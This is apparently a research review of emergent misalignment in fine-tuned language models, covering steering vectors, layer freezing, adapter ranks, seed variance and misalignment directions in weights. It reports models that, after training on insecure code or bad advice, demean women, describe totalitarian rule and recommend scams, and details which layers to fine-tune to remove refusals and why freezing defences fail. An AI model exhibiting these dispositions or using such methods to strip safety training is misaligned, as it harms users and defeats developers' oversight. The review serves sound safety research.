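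| Layer | Misalignment with the adapter | Multiplier used for the vector |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | strong | 150 |
| 31 | moderate | 35 |
| 41 | strong | 20 |
| 51 | almost none | the vector caused no clear misalignment |

The steered models misbehaved in much the same way as the fine-tuned ones. With vectors at layers 21 and 31, the model demeaned women and described totalitarian rule, and at all three layers it recommended making money through crimes such as scams and robbery. But to reach a similar level of misalignment, the experimenters had to raise the multiplier so far that the answers became less coherent than the adapter's.

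If an adapter added the same vector at every token, the extracted average would equal that vector, and a multiplier of 1 would reproduce the adapter's effect. Multipliers of 20 to 150 suggest that the adapters' contribution varied with the input, and that it was either much stronger on the test questions than on the unrelated task or pointed in a different direction on the two. The post suggests that vectors from early layers may be small relative to the activations they are added to. That alone would not explain the large multipliers, because the adapter's own contribution would be just as small.

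The post suggests that emergent misalignment may therefore be spread over several layers, but the test shows only that these averaged vectors fall short. A vector taken from misaligned answers, or optimised to produce them, might do better. When Drake and Eberstadt added a direction taken from misaligned answers at one late layer of a related model, 2.83% of answers were misaligned, against about 1.1% with random directions. The adapters also changed only one layer, although what they added could vary with the input.

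### Training only the lower layers

Ustaomeroglu and Qu also froze part of the model in some of their financial-advice runs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. With adapters on layers 1 to 20 only and no penalty, 38% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 40% when all layers had adapters. Both kinds of run reached similar training losses and gave the trained bad advice about equally often, so this comparison is much better controlled than the one between single layers. It shows that misalignment can spread without changes to the top 12 layers. Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not test training only those 12 layers.

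They tested whether the trained upper layers could produce misalignment alone. They used a model with adapters on all layers, which gave misaligned answers about 32% of the time despite being trained with their penalty. At each generated token, they replaced the activations at layer 20 with those of the original model. No misaligned answers remained, and no answers became incoherent, although layers 21 to 32 still had their trained adapters. In that model, the upper layers therefore depended on a signal already present by layer 20.

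Studies of other kinds of training disagree about which layers matter most. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) reports that in preference learning, where a model learns which of two answers people prefer, training the bottom layers brought large gains and training the top layers brought small ones. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025), which adds safety training to reasoning models, adapters on the middle layers balanced safety and ability better than adapters on early or late layers. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* removed adapters after training and found that those in later layers, such as 44 to 46 and 62, affected the model's output most. Removing an adapter shows how much the finished model relies on it, but if the model had been trained without that adapter, the other layers could have compensated.

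### Early and late layers in the loss of refusal

The most direct comparison of early and late layers concerns the removal of safety training. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, used rank-16 adapters to fine-tune six models on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. They trained only the top four layers in some runs and only the bottom four in others. They gave the models harmful requests from another dataset, counted refusals, and had the safety classifier Llama Guard rate the answers. The table shows the ranges over three seeds for five of the models, all of which refused at least 92% of the requests before fine-tuning.

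| Model | Refusals, top four trained | Refusals, bottom four trained | Unsafe answers, top four trained | Unsafe answers, bottom four trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–1% | 0–3% | 70–75% | 90–94% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0–1% | 0–4% | 3–28% | 77–95% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10–16% | 5–14% | 4–12% | 50–84% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 57–69% | 1–3% | 1–3% | 78–94% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1–3% | 16–30% | 0–2% | 60–74% |

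Training only the bottom four or only the top four layers is usually enough to suppress refusals. Training the bottom four also led every model to give unsafe answers, while training the top four did so consistently only in Llama. Qwen with its top four layers trained almost never refused, but it also almost never gave an unsafe answer. In related runs that froze at least the lower half of each model, two thirds of the answers that were neither refusals nor unsafe contained an explicit legal or ethical warning. Late layers may be able to suppress the wording of a refusal without producing harmful content in its place.

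This fits the weak effect at layer 51 of the Qwen coder, but Lee and colleagues measured compliance with harmful requests, and a model can be emergently misaligned without complying with such requests.

### Freezing the layers that carry refusal

If refusal depends on particular layers, freezing them during fine-tuning should protect it. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2024) proposes this defence for a band of lower or middle layers, such as layers 6 to 12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Freezing the layers before or after the band did not preserve safety, and freezing part of the band helped less than freezing all of it. The tests used ordinary instruction data and data with a hidden attack, but no openly harmful answers.

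Lee and colleagues repeated the test with harmful answers, freezing the published bands in four models. Refusal fell from above 92% to between 0 and 19%, and freezing the same number of layers elsewhere gave similar results. They also located their own region in each of the six models by copying the original model's activations into the damaged model, one layer at a time, to find the depth from which those activations restored refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, that depth was around layer 15. When they froze layers 0 to 17 and repeated the attack, refusal again fell to about zero, and that depth moved to layer 27 or 28. Freezing only layers 0 to 5 left it at 15.

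The location of the damage therefore depended partly on which parts of the model could be trained. The result at layer 20 in the financial-advice model likewise shows only where the misalignment arose in that run. It might arise in higher layers if the lower ones were frozen.

Freezing some layers also makes the others change more. As Lee and colleagues froze more of Llama, the whole update shrank to 0.55 times its size in an unrestricted run, while the average change in each trainable matrix grew to 1.57 times its unrestricted size. Similarly concentrated changes may explain why single-layer adapters made the Qwen coder so much less coherent.

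Freezing did work when there were few harmful examples. With layers 0 to 17 frozen, Llama-3.1-8B kept refusing after 10 harmful examples but not after 25. After training on 100 examples, it still refused 74–92% of requests if 5 of the examples were harmful and the rest benign, but only 8–14% if 15 were harmful. The small number of examples may explain why *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) found freezing much more effective. It fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on only ten examples, designed to give the model a new identity. The jailbreak rate afterwards was 99.8% with no layers frozen, 79.6% with the bottom three frozen and 1.2% with the bottom six frozen.

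Datasets for emergent misalignment usually have thousands of examples, nearly all of them bad. If the same limit applies, freezing a few layers would not keep the misbehaviour narrow. Nobody seems to have tested this by freezing a model's lower layers and training it on insecure code or bad advice.

### Attention and MLP matrices

Most evidence on which matrices matter comes from tasks other than instilling misalignment. When *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* removed all the attention adapters from its reasoning model, performance fell but stayed above the original model's. Removing the MLP adapters reduced performance far more, to below the original model's on one of three tasks. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, training only the MLP matrices worked about as well as training the attention matrices too. Training only the up matrix often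 worked as well as training the whole MLP, but training only the down matrix was noticeably worse.

Attention still plays a part in emergent misalignment. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice, with rank-32 adapters on both attention and MLP matrices. Each attention block has several heads that work in parallel, and the model has 576 heads in total. They copied the output of each of the 368 heads below layer 23 in turn from the misaligned model into the original and measured how far the activations moved along the misalignment direction. They then took the five heads with the largest effect and replaced their outputs with the original model's while the misaligned model was answering.

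| Training data | Misaligned answers, unchanged | Five selected heads replaced | Five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random heads came from the same layers as the selected ones, and their figures are averages over ten sets. Replacing the selected heads did not reduce coherence. The rates are rough because the test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. But in each model, replacing the selected heads reduced misalignment more than replacing any of the ten random sets.

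The result does not show that attention adapters caused the misalignment. A head's output depends on its input, which the MLP adapters in earlier layers have altered, so restoring the head also removes whatever part of those adapters' effect passes through it. The same five heads might contribute to misalignment in a model trained with MLP adapters alone.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared misalignment at equal training loss across individually trained layers, or between attention-only and MLP-only adapters. A study of layers could train every fourth layer of Qwen2.5-32B separately on bad medical advice, and again on good medical advice as a control. With three seeds, this would take 96 runs. Each run would need frequent checkpoints so that layers could be compared at the same loss on held-out examples. If an adapter at layer 51 never reached that loss,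 its low misalignment rate would be weak evidence about late layers. If the adapter did reach that loss and the model still behaved well on unrelated questions, training late layers would be a way to confine the bad advice to medical questions. Repeating the runs on insecure code would test whether the result depends on how openly harmful the data is.

A comparison of attention and MLP adapters also has to account for their size. In Qwen2.5-32B, adapters on the three MLP matrices have three times as many trainable parameters as adapters of the same rank on the four attention matrices, because the MLP matrices are wider. Rank 24 on attention would match the parameter count of rank 8 on the MLP, but each attention adapter could then change its matrix in three times as many directions. The study would therefore need to compare the adapters both at equal rank and at equal parameter count.

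## How much results vary between random seeds

Drake and Eberstadt's figure of 3.4% misaligned answers, for adapters trained on insecure code, is subject to two kinds of chance. One comes from sampling answers. A model's replies are random draws, so another 800 answers from the same model would give a slightly different rate. The standard error of a rate p measured on n answers is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

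which is 0.64 percentage points for a rate of 3.4% and 800 answers. The 95% interval is therefore about 1.3 points either way, from 2.1% to 4.7%.

The other kind comes from training, since a model trained with a new seed may behave differently. The 1.3 points say nothing about that. If models trained with the same recipe have true rates that vary with a standard deviation of τ, the variance of a measured rate is

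τ² + p(1 − p)/n

Sampling more answers shrinks only the second term. A million answers from one model would measure its rate almost exactly, but they wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about the next run's rate.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) isolates the variation that comes from training by setting the sampling temperature to zero, which removes the randomness from the answers. The experimenters fine-tuned each model five times with the same data and settings but different seeds. In the most extreme case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained for four epochs on Dolly, an ordinary instruction dataset, had harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82. Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every case, and the seed affected only the size of the increase.

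### Twelve models with two seeds each

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the widest test of how emergent misalignment varies between seeds, using 12 open models. The effects below are differences in average alignment score on their ten-point scale, and a positive number means the insecure-code model was more misaligned than its secure-code control.

| Model | First seed | Second seed | Gap between seeds |
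|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +3.06 (p < 0.001) | +4.42 (p < 0.001) | 1.36 |
| Qwen3-235B | +1.02 (p < 0.001) | +1.21 (p < 0.001) | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.99 (p = 0.051) | +2.06 (p < 0.001) | 1.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | +1.34 (p = 0.205) | +2.29 (p = 0.010) | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | +0.34 (p = 0.192) | +1.00 (p < 0.001) | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | +0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 (p = 0.038) | 0.70 |
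| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +0.22 (p = 0.287) | +0.18 (p = 0.387) | 0.04 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | +0.29 (p = 0.289) | +0.24 (p = 0.376) | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | −0.28 (p = 0.274) | +0.28 (p = 0.265) | 0.56 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.11 (p = 0.732) | +0.35 (p = 0.299) | 0.24 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −1.46 (p = 0.151) | −0.48 (p = 0.653) | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.07 (p = 0.853) | missing | – |

Of the 11 models with alignment results for both seeds, two became significantly misaligned with both, three with only one, and six with neither. The paper's text also counts six models that never showed the effect, but its main table lists seven. The seventh is Llama-3.1-8B, which has no alignment result for the second seed.

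Schreiber and Goldstein's label for the three models in the middle group, "inconsistent", overstates how much results vary between those models' seeds. If a model's true effect were two standard errors in every run, each run would have about a 52% chance of reaching significance. Both of two runs would reach it 27% of the time and neither would 23% of the time. In the remaining 50%, only one would, and the model would look inconsistent even though its true effect was the same in both runs.

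Comparing the two effects directly avoids this problem. For Llama-3.1-70B, the first p-value implies a standard error of about 0.51. If the second run has the same standard error, the gap of 1.07 between the runs has a standard error of 0.72, and random variation in the sampled answers would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, it would produce a gap as large as the one observed about half the time. DeepSeek-V3.1, which counts as consistent, has a larger gap between its seeds than any of the three inconsistent models.

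Averaging each model's two runs would put all three inconsistent models at least 2.6 standard errors above zero. By that measure, five of the 11 models were misaligned, compared with the two reported in the paper's abstract. However, these standard errors cover only the sampling of answers, and two runs per model are too few to reliably estimate the variation between seeds.

The table's strongest evidence of real variation between runs comes from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model classed as unaffected. Insecure code made it slightly less aligned than secure code did with one seed, and slightly more aligned with the other. The two effects differ by 0.70, or 2.8 standard errors, though the largest of 11 such comparisons would reach that level by chance about 5% of the time. Schreiber and Goldstein also corrected for having run 23 significance tests. Six of the seven positive results remained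 significant, and the same two models remained consistent.

### The link with model size

Larger models tended to show larger effects. After averaging each model's seeds and adding GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between size and effect (p = 0.012), so size accounts for 45% of the variation among the 13 models. The correlation was 0.90 when the training data was medical advice. They suggest that the effect may require a minimum model size, since only models above 200 billion parameters were misaligned with both seeds.

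Size alone does not explain the differences in effect, because models of the same size differed widely. Both DeepSeek models have 671 billion parameters, but their average effects were 3.74 and 1.82. The two 70-billion-parameter Llama models averaged 1.53 and −0.02. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o could account for the correlation with size, and that size is confounded with model family. GPT-4o's size of 200 billion parameters is an outside estimate. Schreiber and Goldstein also chose a separate learning rate for each model, so the strength of training may have varied with size.

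A threshold at 200 billion parameters is also hard to reconcile with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which became misaligned when Drake and Eberstadt trained adapters on the same kind of code. The two groups used different tests, and Drake and Eberstadt's eight questions may be more sensitive than the 240 unfinished sentences. Among models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, Dickson and colleagues (2025) found the opposite trend, with larger models less misaligned, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). So although the correlation is a reason to test large models carefully, it does not show that small ones are safe.

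### Repeated runs of one recipe

Drake and Eberstadt's main comparison, between adapters and full fine-tuning on insecure code, used four seeds per condition. The published rates are consistent with 3,200 answers per condition, 800 from each of four models. If sampling error were the only source of uncertainty, the interval for the adapters' 3.31-point excess over secure code would run from about 2.7 to 3.9. The published interval, 0.84 to 6.28, is more than four times as wide.

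The extra width comes from variation between the eight questions. Drake and Eberstadt computed the interval with a bootstrap, which recalculates the result many times on resampled data. They resampled whole questions, so a question that draws many misaligned answers may appear twice in one recalculation and not at all in the next. The interval indicates whether the effect would hold for another eight questions of the same sort. They do not describe resampling training runs, so the interval probably does not cover variation between seeds.

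One seed seems to have produced a much less misaligned model than the others. It was the fourth seed in an experiment that extracted misalignment directions from several adapter runs, and it had to be left out because only one of the model's 251 coherent prose answers was misaligned. At a true rate of 3.4%, the average for the instruct model, 251 answers would contain eight or nine misaligned ones on average, and the chance of one or none would be about 0.2%. At 1.84%, the base model's average, that chance would still be only about 5%.

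If the weak run is one of the four averaged to get the instruct model's 3.4%, the other three must average about 4.5%. As a rough estimate, the standard deviation between runs is then at least 2 points, three times the sampling error of a single run. Treating the results as four data points, one per run, instead of 3,200 separate answers would give a 95% interval for the adapters' rate of roughly 0 to 7%. The size of the difference between adapters and full fine-tuning is therefore poorly known. There is still fairly good evidence that adapters misalign this model more, because the base model shows the same pattern and the fully fine-tuned models stayed near zero with every seed.

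Most of the paper's other comparisons have one run per condition, as Drake and Eberstadt set out in a table of their evidence. These include:

- the rank ladders at all three model sizes
- full fine-tuning on medical, financial and sports advice
- the penalty on weight movement
- the grid of learning rates and epochs
- the checkpoints from full fine-tuning
- the slopes of the training loss along the misalignment direction.

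Variation between seeds casts more doubt on small effects than on large ones. Full fine-tuning gave misaligned answers 22% of the time after bad medical advice and 1% after good advice, and that 21-point difference is far larger than the seed is likely to cause. In the comparison of adapter ranks, the fall from 7.4% at rank 8 to 5.1% at rank 32 is about one standard deviation between runs. The fall from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64 is harder to explain by the seed, though runs may also vary more where the rate is higher.

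### How similar the misalignment direction is between runs

The same two kinds of chance affect measurements inside the model. Drake and Eberstadt computed a misalignment direction by subtracting a model's average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned answers. To test how much the choice of answers matters, they computed the direction separately from each half of the answers. The two directions were nearly identical, with an estimated reliability of 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement. Directions from separately trained adapters agreed less well, with cosine similarities of 0.75 to 0.84 (angles of 33 to 41 degrees).

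Training produces much the same direction with each seed, whereas unrelated directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions would be almost exactly perpendicular. The runs still differ, and sampling more answers would not remove those differences. Drake and Eberstadt therefore do not report bootstrap intervals for their comparisons of directions. Resampling answers produced intervals only a few thousandths wide, which would have overstated the precision because they leave out the larger variation between seeds.

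The similarity between seeds also gives a scale for comparing datasets. The directions for insecure code and bad medical advice had a similarity of 0.27, or between 0.18 and 0.30 depending on which code run supplied the direction. Two runs on the same code data reach only about 0.8, so 0.8 is a better reference point than 1, but the overlap between datasets is still small by comparison. These figures may make the method look slightly better than it is, because they come only from runs misaligned enough to define a direction.

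In Drake and Eberstadt's first run, full fine-tuning moved the model's activations away from the misalignment direction more strongly on insecure code than on secure code, with a gap of −0.05 in cosine similarity. That difference disappeared over four seeds, where the gap averaged −0.008 with a standard deviation of 0.032. The movement away from the direction did hold up, averaging −0.073 for insecure code and appearing in all four runs.

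### Seeds in other studies

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o with three seeds on each of 26 datasets of advice and code, and did the same with the version of GPT-4o that had no safety training. They plot the runs individually. The contrast between good and bad data holds across subjects as well as seeds, which is stronger evidence than three runs on a single dataset would be. The slightly higher misalignment from subtly wrong answers is an average over these runs, so it may not hold for every subject.

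*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) also uses three seeds, and reports the mean of the three runs for each experiment. A mean alone does not show how much the runs varied. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* uses five seeds for most of its models but only one seed at 70 billion parameters. Because the standard deviations of its effects often exceeded the means, it mainly reports the share of runs in which misalignment fell. It also excludes runs in which the initial training failed to cause misalignment. This makes sense for studying what later training does to a misaligned model, but it removes the evidence on how often the initial training fails.

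Three runs can show that results vary between seeds, but they are too few to measure the variation precisely. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained adapters three times on reasoning data in Greek, changing only the seed. Two models scored near 76 on the test and the third scored 68.7. The estimated standard deviation was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. The variation between seeds was larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe that the paper tested. All three models still wrote their reasoning entirely in Greek, so a recipe can give consistent results on one measure even when its results on another vary widely. The starting model was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its weights, and this may have amplified the variation.

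### How many runs a comparison needs

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference to be detected and on how much runs vary. For two settings with k runs each and a standard deviation of s between measured rates, the standard error of the difference is s√(2/k). The table shows how many runs per setting give a 90% chance of detecting a true difference of a given size with an ordinary t-test at the 5% level. It assumes that s is 2 points, which is roughly the figure for adapters trained on insecure code.

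| True difference in misalignment rate | Runs per setting |
|---|---|
| 9 points | 3 |
| 5 points | 5 |
| 3 points | 11 |
| 2 points | 23 |
| 1 point | 86 |

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* gives similar estimates from its own data: about 11 seeds per condition to detect its largest effect (6.3 points) and about 40 to detect one half that size. Three runs per setting can therefore establish large effects, such as the one from medical advice. Many settings in this literature differ by two or three points, and detecting differences that small takes more runs than anyone has published.

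For a fixed total number of answers, sampling from several training runs gives a more precise estimate of a recipe's average rate than sampling from one. If the true standard deviation between runs is 2 points and the rate is near 3.4%, 800 answers from one model give a standard error of about 2.1 points, while 200 answers from each of four models reduce it to 1.2. Training three more models takes more compute than sampling, but the amount is moderate for adapters trained on a few thousand examples.

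Running more seeds does not remove an error that all the runs share. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work in which re-scoring the same answers with another judge or threshold substantially changed the measured misalignment. Rao and colleagues found that the outcome depended on surface features of the data such as answer length, which would be the same whatever the seed. Experimenters can check for such errors by varying the judge, the questions and the wording of the data as well as the seed.

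Pairing runs by seed can reduce the number needed. The experimenter trains both settings with the same seed and analyses the difference within each pair. If ρ is the correlation between the two rates in a pair, the standard error becomes s√(2(1 − ρ)/k), so a correlation of 0.5 halves the number of runs. Pairing makes most sense when the settings differ only in learning rate or in a penalty, because both runs can then start from the same adapter weights and use the examples in the same order. Adapters of rank 1 and rank 64 cannot share starting weights because their matrices have different shapes. An adapter and a fully fine-tuned model can share only the order of the data.

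None of these studies reports how strongly paired runs correlate, so an experimenter should not count on pairing to reduce the number of seeds needed. Publishing the misalignment rate for every run, including runs where misalignment did not appear, would let others estimate the correlation. A two-sided test that uses only the direction of each pair's difference needs at least six pairs to reach a p-value below 0.05, because five pairs that all agree give 0.0625.

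## What the adapter's weights show about the learned change

Two runs with the same misalignment rate may have changed the model in the same way or in quite different ways, and counting bad answers cannot distinguish the two. With open models, researchers can compare the changes themselves. An adapter stores everything that training changed in the thin matrices A and B, so it seems natural to compare those matrices between runs. But many pairs of matrices describe the same change. For any invertible r × r matrix R,

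BA = (BR)(R⁻¹A)

and the model behaves identically with either pair.

Take a rank-2 adapter with columns b₁ and b₂ in B and rows a₁ and a₂ in A. Its product is b₁a₁ + b₂a₂, which also equals

b₁(a₁ − a₂) + (b₁ + b₂)a₂

Deleting the second component removes b₂a₂ from the first version and (b₁ + b₂)a₂ from the second. "The adapter's second direction" therefore has no fixed meaning, and *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025) makes the same point about all rank indices. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, deleting one component can change the product by any amount above a minimum, depending only on which equivalent pair the experimenter uses. At rank 1, R is a single number that can rescale b and a or flip both their signs, but it can't change the line along which b points, so a rank-1 adapter is much easier to interpret.

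### Measures that do not depend on the factors

One safe comparison treats the two products BA as long vectors and takes the cosine between them. Another compares subspaces, the sets of directions that the adapters can use. *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (2024) scores the similarity of two matrices X and Y with r₁ and r₂ columns as

‖U_YᵀU_X‖² / min(r₁, r₂)

where U_X and U_Y contain perpendicular unit vectors that span the columns of X and Y, and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. *LoRA-Muon* (2026) proves that the subspaces of the factors are the same for every choice of R. When both have the same size, the score is the average squared cosine of the principal angles between them, the form that *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) uses.

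Suppose one adapter can write along the first two axes of a three-dimensional space, and another along the first axis and the line halfway between the second and third. The principal angles are 0° and 45°, and the score is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. In a space of 5,120 dimensions, two random 32-dimensional subspaces would score about 32/5,120, or 0.006. The score doesn't measure how strongly each adapter uses each direction, so two adapters can share a subspace and still make very different changes within it.

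A high similarity score can also come from the starting values. Ban and Ji (2025), in *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*, trained adapters for Llama 2 7B on classification and on summarisation. The A matrices were very similar across the two tasks when both runs began from the same random A, but had little in common when the starting values differed, even on the same task. B was more similar across seeds and tasks, and most of the change in direction during training took place in B. If two misaligned models trained with the same seed have similar A matrices, the seed is enough to explain the similarity.

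Comparisons also need a baseline from harmless fine-tuning. *Shared LoRA Subspaces for almost Strict Continual Learning* (2026) reports that one set of basis vectors can reconstruct many ordinary adapters of the same model without much loss of performance. *Pin Once, Swap Light* (2026) finds almost no cosine similarity between the full updates for two sets of school mathematics problems. These results are compatible, because vectors in the same plane can be perpendicular. A shared subspace or a low cosine between two misaligned models therefore can't be called unusual until the same test has been run on harmless adapters of that model.

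### Movement along the misalignment direction

Drake and Eberstadt measured activations instead of the factors. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on a fixed set of inputs, took the difference between their average activations in the late layers, and computed its cosine with the misalignment direction. A positive cosine means that fine-tuning moved the model towards misaligned answers. The table gives the results for the 32B model trained on insecure code. The last column is the squared cosine, the share of the change's squared length that lies along the misalignment direction.

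| Training | Cosine with misalignment direction | Share of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | +0.17 | 2.9% |
| Rank 32 | +0.11 | 1.2% |
| Rank 64 | +0.05 | 0.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | −0.10 | 1.0% |

Random directions give cosines near zero. The cosine and the broad misalignment rate both fall as rank rises, and the cosine turns negative under full fine-tuning. Even at rank 1, about 97% of the change points in other directions.

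In the instruct model, much of the rest points back towards the base model that Qwen's developers built it from. Drake and Eberstadt used the difference between the instruct and base models' activations as a second axis. The cosine with the direction back to the base model was 0.75 to 0.80, which corresponds to 56% to 64% of the squared length. This range held for both adapters and full fine-tuning, and for both insecure and secure code.

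This is evidence against the interpretation in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning wears away alignment and lets older misbehaviour return. Fully fine-tuned models moved back towards the base model as far as any others but were hardly misaligned. In the base model, the adapter trained on insecure code moved activations slightly towards the instruct model (+0.24) but still produced some misalignment. The large shift in the instruct model may partly reflect the prompt format, since Drake and Eberstadt trained on plain text without the chat markers normally used with instruct models.

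They describe the negative cosine under full fine-tuning as a reversal that no adapter rank produces. Over four seeds, however, the cosine was nearly as negative for secure code (−0.065 on average) as for insecure code. Full fine-tuning on code moves this model away from the misalignment direction whether or not the code is secure, so the negative sign is weak evidence about how the model learned to write insecure code.

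The positive movement is more specific, since adapters trained on secure code had cosines close to zero. But the comparison slightly favours adapters, because Drake and Eberstadt computed the direction from adapter-trained models, including some of those they then measured.

### How much of the weight update points the same way

A similar test uses only the weights and needs no inputs. If p is the misalignment direction and ΔW is the update to a matrix that writes into the residual stream, the length of pᵀΔW measures how strongly the update can write along p. For a rank-1 adapter, pᵀΔW is proportional to (p·b)a, so it depends on how closely b points along p. Drake and Eberstadt divided the update's projection onto p by the value expected by chance, and pooled the results from four seeds.

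| Training | Insecure code | Secure code |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter, base model | 3.15 | 1.37 |
| Adapter, instruct model | 3.68 | 1.71 |
| Full fine-tuning, base model | 1.32 | 1.28 |
| Full fine-tuning, instruct model | 1.43 | 1.45 |

Only adapters trained on insecure code stand out, with a value a little over twice that for secure code. Even so, only a small part of their update lies along the misalignment direction. By chance, one direction out of 5,120 would account for 1/5,120 of an update's squared size. If 3.68 is a ratio of lengths, the misalignment direction accounts for 3.68²/5,120, or about 0.3%.

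Scores above 1 are also common for directions unrelated to misalignment. After full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the instruct model's update scored 2.40 on the misalignment direction and 2.00 on a sentiment direction. The base model's update scored 2.16 and 2.01. Drake and Eberstadt call these two checks confounded and rely on activations for the medical models instead. They give no sentiment score for the adapters, so the secure-code runs are the only evidence that the adapter score of 3.68 is specific to misalignment.

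A different test in weight space could not separate training that causes misalignment from training that does not. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) computes a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the original weights would raise a measure of misalignment fastest, and compares it with the full updates of three misaligned models. The cosines were only 0.0028 to 0.0037. The first training step on insecure code scored five to seven times higher, but the first step on ordinary, harmless chat scored higher still. One reason for the failure is that a gradient only describes the effect of small changes to the starting weights, and a full epoch moves the weights further than that.

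### Cutting the update down to its strongest components

Any update can be written as a sum of rank-1 components ordered by strength:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Keeping only the first R terms shows how many components a behaviour needs. Drake and Eberstadt did this to the fully fine-tuned 32B medical model, with R up to 256. Misalignment rose with each increase in R and levelled off near the full model's rate, but it stayed near zero in a model trained on good medical advice. They conclude that the misalignment learned from medical advice is spread over many components, unlike the low-rank change that adapters learn from insecure code.

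The conclusion may hold for that update, but truncation also makes an update smaller, and a smaller update would probably cause less misalignment whatever its rank. Scaling each truncated update back to its original size would separate the effect of size from the effect of removing components. Openly harmful advice also doesn't need a high-rank change to cause misalignment, because Rao and colleagues misaligned a 14B model on financial advice with one rank-1 adapter. The update could have many components simply because full fine-tuning produces them, whatever the data.

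*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) reports that one fine-tuning update had 97% of full rank, counting only components with at least 1% of the strength of the largest. By the same measure, the difference between two random initialisations of the same model, which is pure noise, had 99.6%. A high count alone is therefore very weak evidence about what a model has learned. Truncation has the advantage of testing behaviour, so components that contribute only noise should not affect the result.

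The behavioural test on insecure code was inconclusive because truncated updates gave at most 1.5% misaligned answers, and truncated updates from secure code showed the same small rise. Drake and Eberstadt therefore measured activations again to see whether the main components of the full fine-tuning update had strengthened the misaligned disposition while weaker ones cancelled it. If so, the truncated update should have moved activations towards misalignment. The cosine was −0.12 with one component and −0.08 with either 32 or all components, compared with +0.14 for a rank-32 adapter on the same inputs, which makes this kind of cancellation unlikely.

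### Transplanting and removing the direction

Drake and Eberstadt tested whether the direction contributes to misalignment or only correlates with it by adding it to models that had never been trained on bad data. They added the direction from a misaligned version of the instruct model to the base model's activations at one late layer. They also added a direction from a misaligned base model to a model trained on secure code. The two models in each pair had only pretraining in common. The rates below are shares of 2,000 answers.

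| Recipient | Misalignment direction | Random direction | Nothing added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.55% | 0.90% | 0.55% |
| Model trained on secure code | 3.35% | 0.05% | 0.15% |

All the misaligned answers were prose, and they came from all eight questions. A sentiment direction of the same length gave 0.38% misaligned answers. The misalignment direction therefore has a causal effect, about as large as that of the rank-32 adapters trained on insecure code. Steering also made the models less coherent. The published rates imply that only about 72% of the base model's answers and 64% of the other model's were coherent.

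The effect of adding the direction also depends on which model receives it. When Drake and Eberstadt added it to the model fully fine-tuned on insecure code, at most 0.25% of answers were misaligned. An instruct model included to confirm that the method worked did not respond either, so the result does not show that full fine-tuning suppresses the disposition. After they recalibrated the strength, the base model gave coherent misaligned answers, but both instruct models still did not. They suggest that the base model represents the disposition but needs instruction training to express it coherently, which is hard to reconcile with this result.

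For the reverse test, Drake and Eberstadt removed the direction from the medical model's activations while it answered. Misalignment fell from 21.4% to 9.8% when they removed it in the most sensitive band of layers, and stayed near 22% when they removed a random direction. Removing it in all layers reduced misalignment to 3.1% but made the answers somewhat less coherent. Removing the insecure-code direction instead did not reduce misalignment. They call the medical direction causally necessary, but nearly half of the misalignment remained in the main test, so the model evidently has other ways to produce it.

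### Do different training sets produce the same direction?

The code direction's failure to help in the medical model bears on a wider dispute about whether different kinds of bad data all lead to the same direction. Soligo and colleagues found that models misaligned on different datasets have very similar misalignment directions, with cosines mostly above 0.8 according to later summaries. They could also suppress misalignment in one model with a direction from another. In *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior*, Arturi and colleagues argued for a similar convergence in the weights. If all bad data led to one direction, developers could look for it in any model they had fine-tuned.

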